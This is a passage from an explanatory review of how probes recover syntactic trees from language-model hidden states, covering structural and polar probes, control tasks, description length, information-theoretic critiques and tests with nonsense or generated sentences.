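| Source of the tree | UUAS | Rank correlation | Roots found |
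|---|---|---|---|
| Chain joining each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, averages that favour nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
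| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Many links in a syntax tree join neighbouring words, so the chain scores higher than one may expect. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" it gets three of the six links right. The probe's score of 82.5 is therefore best compared with the chain's 48.9, or with the 59.8 that the probe reached on an untrained network. Hewitt and Manning found that the probe's trees for the untrained network were mostly chains with simple deviations.

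The probe scored only 26.8 on vectors without context, so training $B$ on annotated trees is not enough to produce accurate trees from just any informative vectors. It scored lower than the chain because those vectors carry no information about word order.

The syntactic information also fits in few dimensions. Raising the rank of $B$ beyond 64 or 128 did not improve results further in any of the three models, whose hidden states have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

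Stanford NLP also shows the predicted distances for four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contained obvious mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close. They mostly stayed close even when the verb was wrongly plural, so BERT was probably not just matching the verb with a noun of the same number. The post presents the four sentences as an illustration rather than a test.

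### A parser of the same size

A parser is a program that assigns trees to sentences, and researchers had been training parsers on treebanks for decades. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked what the structural probe gained from its unusual training objective. They kept its distance formula and trained $B$ with the loss of a parser from 2005, the structured perceptron:

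$$\ell = \sum_{(u,v) \in T} d_B(u,v) \;-\; \min_{T'} \sum_{(u,v) \in T'} d_B(u,v)$$

The first sum is the total length of the links in the annotated tree $T$, and the second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. With the invented distances above, the annotated tree has length $0.8 + 0.9 + 1.3 = 3.0$ and the minimum spanning tree has length $0.8 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.9$, so the loss is 0.1. Training pulls "keys" and "rusty" together and pushes "cabinet" and "rusty" apart until the annotated tree is the shortest. The loss does not depend on the distance of 2.4 between "cabinet" and "are", because neither tree links those words. The structural probe's loss includes the error in that distance, and its errors over all six pairs add up to 2.1.

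Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using UD trees in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When the researchers replaced each method's raw distances with the distances in the tree it had predicted, the gap in rank correlation shrank to an average of 0.0006, in the parser's favour. Most of the structural probe's advantage had come from distances that the parser is not trained to get right.

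They tentatively recommend UUAS because it is established and better understood, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure has to show why it matters. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, reply that UUAS alone is not enough. A probe could reach a perfect UUAS by placing linked words close together and all other pairs far apart, without reproducing any of the longer distances.

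UUAS and rank correlation test different claims. UUAS directly tests whether a simple method can read the links of a tree from BERT's vectors, and the structural probe understates how well this can be done. Hewitt and Manning made the stronger claim that distance in the vector space reflects the tree distance between every pair of words, which only the rank correlation tests. They conceded that other probes would parse better, and described their own as testing "an extremely strict notion" of syntax. Still, the hidden states and the form of the probe were the same in both cases, so the 11-point difference in English shows that a structural probe's UUAS does not measure how much syntax a model contains.

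### One set of directions for many languages

Chi and colleagues applied the structural probe to multilingual BERT, a single model that Google trained on text in 104 languages. They tested it on 11 languages, using UD trees. UUAS averaged 76.8 and ranged from 66.3 for Chinese to 83.7 for Czech. The average was 22 points higher than that of the better baseline for each language, which was either the chain or a version of the model with random weights in its layers.

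They then trained the probe on some languages and tested it on others. When trained on ten languages and tested on the eleventh, it had an average UUAS of 70.4 and kept about 70% of the gain over the baselines. Results were much weaker for Chinese, at 51.3 against a baseline of 44.2. Transfer also worked better between languages whose separately trained matrices had picked out similar directions.

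A probe trained only on English recovered French links between nouns and adjectives about equally well in either word order, even though nearly all English adjectives in the treebank come before the noun. It recovered 90.6% of the links when the adjective came before the noun and 89.8% when it came after.

UD's trees are similar across languages, which probably helps one matrix work on both languages' vectors, but the model must also represent the links in similar ways. Chi and colleagues could not rule out that shared word fragments account for part of the transfer, although transfer also occurred between languages that share few of them.

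For every annotated link, they also computed the difference between the two words' vectors, $B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dependent}})$, and plotted 100,000 of these differences in two dimensions. The differences formed clusters that largely matched UD's relation types across languages, even though the probe had been trained without relation labels.

Some clusters did not match UD's relations. Adjectives before and after the noun formed separate clusters, although UD has one relation for both. Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Indirect objects clustered with direct objects, but UD distinguishes the two. Words like "not" formed their own cluster. Earlier versions of UD had a separate relation for them, but its maintainers dropped it.

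A classifier trained on UD's relations could not have produced these groupings. They still depend on annotation, because the treebank determined which pairs of words to plot and which word in each pair was the head. Chi and colleagues also compared the groupings with UD by eye, using t-SNE, a plotting method that can exaggerate clusters. When they plotted the same differences along the first two principal components instead, they found no clear pattern.

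### Adding the type and direction of links

Distances alone do not distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in each sentence. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, had already built a linear probe that predicts labelled trees. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, looked for the labels in the geometry of the word vectors. Their polar probe still uses the distance between two words' vectors to show whether the words are linked, and it uses the direction from one vector to the other to show the type of link.

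Write $s = h_u - h_v$ for a link between words $u$ and $v$. The polar probe adds a second loss, an average over pairs of links:

$$L_A = \text{average of } \big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - y\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so training makes all subject links point one way and all object links point perpendicular to them. The full loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times $L_A$. To label a new link, the researchers compare its direction with the average direction for each type and choose the closest match. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

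They trained the probe on an English UD treebank. At layer 16, the best layer in each model, it got the words, type and direction right for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral. Llama 2 and Mistral are left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters. UUAS stayed at the level of the structural probe. The probe again worked best with few dimensions, about 128.

To test the directions alone, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type have more similar directions than two links of different types. Guessing would score 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw hidden states 80%. The researchers think the raw hidden states do well because words with the same part of speech lie near each other, so any link from a determiner to a noun has roughly the same direction. With a randomly initialised language model the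 score was 50%, so the probe's training objective could not create the pattern by itself.

No vectors can satisfy both parts of the loss perfectly in every sentence. In "the heavy old keys", both adjectives modify "keys" in the same way. If both links have length 1 and the same direction, "heavy" and "old" have the same position, although they are two links apart in the tree. Coenen and colleagues' exact solution avoids this by giving every link in a sentence its own direction, whereas the polar probe makes links of the same type share a direction. The unchanged UUAS suggests that this compromise does little harm in ordinary sentences.

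Diego-Simón and colleagues speculated that the brain might encode syntax in a similar way. *Tree-like Neural Codes for Syntax in the Human Brain* tests a related idea by using a neural network's vectors to predict recordings from electrodes in people's brains. A few components explained most of the predictions, and components that form a tree-like code accounted for the responses between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after a word ended. The abstract describes this as partial evidence that the brain represents syntactic trees.

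### How trees develop from layer to layer

UUAS is usually highest in the middle layers, but a single score for the whole tree does not show which links appear first. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) combined the structural probe with the "expected layer" from the pipeline experiments. They scored two parts of each tree separately. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", one part consists of the main verb's links to "film", "reviews" and "from", and the other of the links inside the phrases, such as the one between "positive" and "reviews".

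In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the main verb's links. Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT builds its trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, both kinds of link had similar expected layers. The distance between linked words in the sentence may explain part of the pattern in BERT. In the film sentence, the links inside phrases all join neighbouring words, while two of the verb's three links have other words in between.

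Someya and colleagues also looked at agreement in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, the main verb's links tended to appear in earlier layers than usual, while in BERT-large's failures they appeared in later ones. Someya and colleagues infer that a certain range of layers is best for connecting the parts of a sentence. The evidence for this is weak, because the models failed only 16 and 17 times and showed opposite patterns.

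### Which links the probe recovers

A UUAS of 80 could mean that the probe is fairly good at all relations, or excellent at some and poor at others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed the share of recovered links separately for each relation in the Penn Treebank. They tested five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters.

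The differences were large. The probe did best on relations with a small vocabulary and rigid phrasing, such as fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries. It recovered verbs' objects better than their subjects. It did worst on links between clauses, such as that from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency does not explain this, since clauses of that kind are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries.

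Two factors predicted most of the variation. The first was the number of words between the linked words. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words and then levelled off. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that structural probes tend to link words that stand close together. The second factor was how varied a relation's heads are, with more variety meaning lower accuracy. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that accounts for how similar the heads' vectors are, so a relation whose heads are all near-synonyms counts as less varied than one with equally many unrelated heads.

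If a model represented "is the object of" as a fully abstract relation, it should not matter which words fill it. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore read their result as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. They suggest that attention picks out a word's head less reliably when the possible heads lie in many different directions. The 2022 labelled probe also did worse on relations with a wide range of possible words, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this partly to the probe. A full parser, which has far more parameters and also adjusts the language model, handled such cases better. The limit may therefore be in what a single linear map can extract, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

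### What the design assumes

The procedure always returns exactly one tree. Any set of distances has a minimum spanning tree, even distances between random vectors, so getting a tree is no evidence that the model has one. Only the tree's agreement with the annotation counts as evidence, and the annotation also contains one tree per sentence. In "I saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" can describe the man or the seeing. A model that represented both readings might place "telescope" at similar distances from "saw" and "man", and its tree would be scored as right or wrong depending on which distance was slightly smaller.

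Trees of this kind also leave out structure that many linguists recognise. In "She wants to leave", "she" is the person who wants and the person who would leave, but a basic UD tree links it only to "wants". Phrases are missing too. As Someya and colleagues point out, the method measures distances between tokens, and a noun phrase has no token of its own. The structural probe is therefore more closely tied to dependency grammar than the classifiers that recovered phrase-structure trees were.

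The probe also assumes that one linear map works for all sentences, that every link should have the same length, and that squared distances add up along a path. A model that represents syntax in some other way could score badly. Alternatives, including the one in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021), also assume a particular mathematical form for the distance.

Finally, the probe learns from annotated trees. One reviewer of the parser comparison objected that a parser is trained on trees, so it cannot show that a model found trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, in the form of distances. The baselines show that $B$ cannot impose trees on just any vectors, but not that the annotators' trees fit the model best or that $B$ relies on syntax alone. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall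 Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) examined the second point with nonsense sentences.

Hewitt and Manning argued that distances make the choice of annotation scheme less important. Training a probe to identify heads requires deciding whether "to" or "cabinet" heads "to the cabinet". With distances, the model can differ from the annotators on such points and still have roughly the same overall structure. Many distances change by only one link, but UUAS counts only the links themselves. If "to" is the head, a link between "keys" and "to" replaces the one between "keys" and "cabinet". Researchers can also test for distances that UD does not contain, as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does with structures from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory.

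## What a probe's accuracy shows about the model

A probe can score well for two reasons that have little to do with grammar in the language model. It may have learned the task from its training labels, using the hidden states only to tell one word from another. Or it may rely on information in the hidden states that tends to accompany syntax, such as word meaning or which words are adjacent. Researchers have developed controls for both problems, but a result that passes the controls for one can still suffer from the other.

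### Control tasks and selectivity

If a model's vector for "keys" is recognisable in every sentence, a probe can usually tag the word correctly by memorising that it is most often a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can memorise tags. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in all contexts, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Grammatical information doesn't help with this control task, because the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

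| Word | Annotators' tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | verb |
| keys | noun | preposition |
| to | preposition | noun |
| the | determiner | verb |
| cabinet | noun | noun |
| are | auxiliary | adjective |
| rusty | adjective | determiner |

Suppose two probes both get all seven real tags right, but the first also gets six of the random tags right and the second only three. Both have 100% accuracy on the real tags, but the first has a selectivity of 14 points and the second 57. The first probe could also have got most of the real tags right by memorising them.

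Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo with the Penn Treebank's 45 tags. They also trained probes to find each word's head. For the control version of this task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tags | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
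| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | Tags | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | Tags | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Heads | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | Heads | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the tagging probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the probe used nearly all of its extra capacity to memorise. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

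Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. An untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the model has learned about their categories.

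Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a lookup table can solve the control task as well as any classifier, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people also memorise words when they learn a language. The control task also lacks the ambiguity of real tagging, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

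A probe's score on random tags also depends on how easily it can recognise words from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that gives the task to the language model as a prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the labels.

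The check is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents it as a baseline for probing. Researchers also adapt the random labels to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which is not about grammar, assigns the labels by a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone predicts part of the outcome.

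### Description length

Two probes may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes this difference into account. In their example, Alice has the hidden states and tags of a treebank, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so Alice has to send the tags in blocks.

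She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per tag if there are $K$ possible tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = N_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(z_w \mid h_w)}$$

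where $N_1$ is the number of tags in the first block, and $q_b(z_w \mid h_w)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $b$ gives to the correct tag of word $w$.

Suppose there are 400 words, four possible tags, and blocks of 100, 100 and 200 words. The first block takes 200 bits. If the probe then gives the correct tags a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.8 in the third, they take 100 and 64 bits, for a total of 364. With random tags, the probabilities might be only 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 574 bits. Even if both probes eventually reached the same accuracy, the code would be shorter for the real tags because the probe learned them from fewer examples.

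Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using a large probe with low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

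On layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real tags.

In a second version of the method, Alice sends a description of the probe itself. Training removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in sending the tags, so researchers don't have to choose the probe's size by hand. In one test on ELMo's first layer, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

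Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another tagging experiment, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate, against 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The code was 192 kilobits long for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the one with random weights.

### How much information a hidden state can hold

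Pimentel and colleagues also questioned what probing is supposed to measure. They treat it as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. The true remaining uncertainty is never higher than a probe's expected loss, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They call it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether a probe extracts linguistic structure or learns the task.

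They then apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that computation on data cannot add information about anything outside it. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ alone, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require training a probe. The same argument applies to an untrained network that gives different vectors to different sentences.

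Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much context adds in practice. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vectors also identify the word, but real probes have limited training data.

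For dependency relations, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues describe the gains as small, at most 12%, but that percentage is a share of the total uncertainty. In English, where the gain was largest, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, less than half as much.

### Usable information and inductive bias

The theorem assumes a probe with unlimited power. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but is useless to a reader without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define this ease more rigorously. They mention one possible existing definition, by Xu and colleagues (2020), which limits the probes to a chosen family $V$:

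$$I_V(R \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T \mid R)$$

Each $H_V$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family $V$ can reach, with or without the hidden state. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this usable information. If $V$ contains only linear classifiers, a layer can increase the usable information by rearranging vectors so that a flat boundary separates nouns from verbs.

In *Conditional Probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this idea to measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline $B$, such as the identity of the word:

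$$H_V(T \mid B) - H_V(T \mid B, R)$$

This deals with memorised words more directly than selectivity does, because the probe has the word's identity in both cases. But the result still depends on which probes are in the family.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let the data choose the probe. They ask how well the hidden states and a probe suit the task together, and measure this by the Bayesian evidence:

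$$p(T \mid R, P) = \int p(T \mid R, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

$P$ is a type of probe and $\theta$ a particular setting of its weights. The formula averages the probability of the correct labels over all settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before training. This penalises needless flexibility. For example, four words with two possible tags each have 16 possible labellings. A flexible probe that can produce all of them equally easily gives the correct one a probability of 1/16. A more rigid probe that can produce only four, including the correct one, gives it 1/4. A probe too simple to produce the correct labelling gives it 0.

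Immer and colleagues compared vectors using the best probe for each, chosen from linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. In 28 tasks, random vectors never beat those from trained models. BERT was better than fastText for dependency relations in all six languages, but fastText was better for tense and for all the Turkish single-word tasks. They attribute the Turkish result to fastText's use of word fragments, which suits a language that expresses much of its grammar with endings. The best probe for single words and dependency relations usually had a hidden layer, so a linear probe is not necessarily the fairest choice.

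These replies to the theorem drop the idea that a probe measures how much syntax a model contains. A probe can show that some labels are easier to extract from one set of vectors than from another, for a given family of probes and amount of training data. An easily extracted signal can still come from something other than syntax.

### Information about neighbouring words

Many researchers assume that a probe given only one word's vector must be extracting grammatical information that the language model has already computed. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested whether the vector also reveals the surrounding words. They trained small probes to predict which word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, appeared up to three places to the left or right.

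| Word to predict | Layer 0 of BERT | Best layer of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 6–12% | 62.3% (layer 3) |
| Previous word | 6–12% | 51.2% (layer 2) |
| Two places away | 6–12% | 24.2% (layer 6) |
| Three places away | 5.9% | 14.7% |

A tagging probe could use this information as a simple tagger uses a window of words. It might learn that a word between "the" and "are" is probably a noun, even if BERT does not represent nouns as a category. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who reports linguistic structure in word vectors should be able to reject it. Comparisons with random tags or with vectors without context cannot rule it out, because neither depends on context. An untrained network that mixes in neighbouring words is a stronger baseline, but a trained network may beat it only because it preserves those words better.

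Probes for parts of speech peak in earlier layers of BERT than probes for dependencies, but this does not necessarily mean that BERT processes them in separate stages. Information about adjacent words peaks in early layers, and information about more distant words peaks later. Parts of speech depend mostly on adjacent words and dependencies on a wider context, so their probes would peak in the same order even without separate stages.

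Probes that named dependency relations were more accurate on layer 0 than on layer 6 when trained on up to 1,024 examples, but less accurate when trained on more. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that probes first learn simple cues such as the word "the", which are clearest in layer 0. A small training set can therefore favour vectors that identify words well over vectors that encode syntax.

The experiment shows that probes could use neighbouring words but doesn't establish that they do. The low accuracy three places away makes the hypothesis less convincing for long-distance relations, though the probe may need only a similar word rather than the exact one. In the edge-probing experiments on ELMo, probes limited to nearby words had also done poorly on such relations.

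### Test items that a probe can memorise

A probe does not need context if the test set repeats the training set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets, including those most often used for tagging and dependencies. They counted the test items (single words or pairs of words) that had appeared in training with only one label. These made up 97% of the Penn Treebank's tagging items and 90% of those in the UD English Web Treebank.

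They removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. Filtering reduced BERT's tagging accuracy on the web treebank by 16% and the random copy's by 59%, so the random copy's accuracy had depended much more on repeated words. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the remaining items from this treebank.

| Task | Items removed | BERT | BERT with random weights |
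|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.7% | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Dependency relation | 38.0% | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| Whether two words are linked | 42.4% | 66.5 | 62.7 |

In earlier studies, probes had often scored almost as well on random networks as on trained ones, and many researchers blamed overly powerful probes. In Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiments, the test data were a large part of the cause, and a simple probe could reveal the difference once the data were filtered. They therefore question whether description length is needed for such large datasets, arguing that the length of a simple probe's description depends only on the number of parameters and examples. But the total description length also includes the bits needed to encode the labels using the fitted probe, and that number differs between good and bad vectors.

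The small gap for linked words may come from the design of the probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words, and a linear probe cannot use that average to test whether the two vectors match. The gap grew from 3.9 to 6.6 points when the probe had a hidden layer. The difference between trained and untrained versions of ELMo was much larger with the structural probe, which compares the two vectors directly.

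### Nonsense sentences

Word meanings also provide clues to which words are linked. In "The chef cooked the soup", a probe could connect "chef" and "soup" to "cooked" because chefs cook and people cook soup. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed such clues by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in UD test sentences with invented words that had suitable endings. "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much", with the same tree. They trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on both the original and altered test sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

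The probe trained with the parser's loss scored an average of 15.4 UUAS points lower on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe that used fastText vectors combined with word positions.

The structural probe's rank correlations fell closer to those of a baseline that always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence's length, whatever its words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a chain that joins each word to the next.

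The baselines score so well partly because there are few possible unlabelled, undirected trees for a short sentence. A five-word sentence has only 125, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and UD's relation labels raises the number to more than a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes use meaning, but they do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The invented words were absent from the probes' training data and mostly absent from the language models' training data. A tokenizer also tends to split such words into unusual fragments. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the missing meaning.

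Replacing words with other real words avoids this problem. Arps and colleagues' phrase-structure classifiers kept most of their accuracy on sentences with such replacements. In 2024, they built similar nonce treebanks from UD data in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, with rules for each language to keep the sentences grammatical. Dependency probes also lost some accuracy on these sentences but kept most of it. The replacements hurt word prediction more in left-to-right models than in models that use context from both directions.

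Meaning accounts for part of a probe's score, but probably not most of it. Nonsense sentences keep their original function words, endings and word order, so a probe tested on them could still be using information about neighbouring words.

### Sentences that vary one factor at a time

In ordinary text, linked words that are far apart also tend to sit in complicated sentences, which makes it hard to tell what causes a probe's errors. In their 2025 paper, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences to separate such factors. They built three benchmarks, each with one to three levels of nesting:

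| Structure | Example with two levels |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

They also lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun. They trained structural and polar probes on ordinary UD sentences, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral, and checked whether the probes recovered the link between subject and verb.

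They found that the probes favour words that stand close together. When adverbs separated the words, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe, perhaps because it also learns the types of links.

The second is that linguistic structure causes errors. Accuracy fell for links deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. In the sentences with prepositional phrases, the polar probe made more errors when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, so that the verb's form fitted both. Ungrammatical verb forms also led to more errors.

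In centre-embedded sentences, however, accuracy was higher for deeper links. The innermost subject and verb, such as "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, so the distance between words affected accuracy more than depth did.

Third, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes recovered links between surprising words about as well as links between predictable ones. They measured each word's surprisal, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives the word after the preceding text. This finding is consistent with the results for invented words, because a surprising real word still has a meaning and a familiar vector.

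Despite these errors, the probes recovered links in ordinary text far more accurately than raw distances or a baseline that used only word order.

The polar probe made errors even when only one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. The effect was weaker for BERT-large than for the left-to-right models. People also make more agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but they rarely misunderstand such a simple sentence.

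In Someya and colleagues' agreement test, BERT-large almost always chose the right verb form when one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. The model must have some way of connecting the verb to its subject, or at least to the subject's number, that a probe for whole trees does not reliably detect. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe's training data may be partly responsible for its errors, since most linked words in a treebank are neighbours. A probe's errors, like its successes, may therefore come from the probe rather than the language model.

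### Reconstructing hidden states from linguistic features

Even when a label is easy to extract, it may describe only a small part of what is in the vector. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction. Their encoding probe receives linguistic features and predicts the hidden state. It is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and they measure its error by the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

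$$UV = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}_i$ is the predicted hidden state and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Shen and colleagues first train the probe on all the features, then remove one group, retrain it and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.50 with all features, 0.54 without the grammatical features and 0.65 without the features that identify words. Grammar then explains 0.04 of the variance beyond what the words explain. If the grammatical features only repeated information about the words, removing them would leave the unexplained variance at 0.50.

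The encoding probe differs most clearly from an ordinary probe on speech. An ordinary probe of wav2vec2, a speech model, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies don't establish that the speaker matters more in the model's vectors, because the two tasks are not equally difficult. Removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs raised its error more than removing the speaker did. After Shen and colleagues retrained the model to recognise speakers, speech sounds contributed almost nothing to its top layers, although an ordinary probe could still identify them there.

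They then applied the method to BERT, using fastText vectors to represent the words and an automatic parser's output to represent the grammar. Removing either one raised the error, and removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that the correlation between words and grammatical labels cannot fully explain why probes succeed.

However, Shen and colleagues count the word's position and the length of the sentence as grammatical features, along with parts of speech, relations and depth in the tree. BERT adds position codes to its token vectors, so position may account for some of the rise. FastText vectors contain nothing about the neighbouring words, which leaves the context-only hypothesis open. Shen and colleagues warn that a feature group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are.

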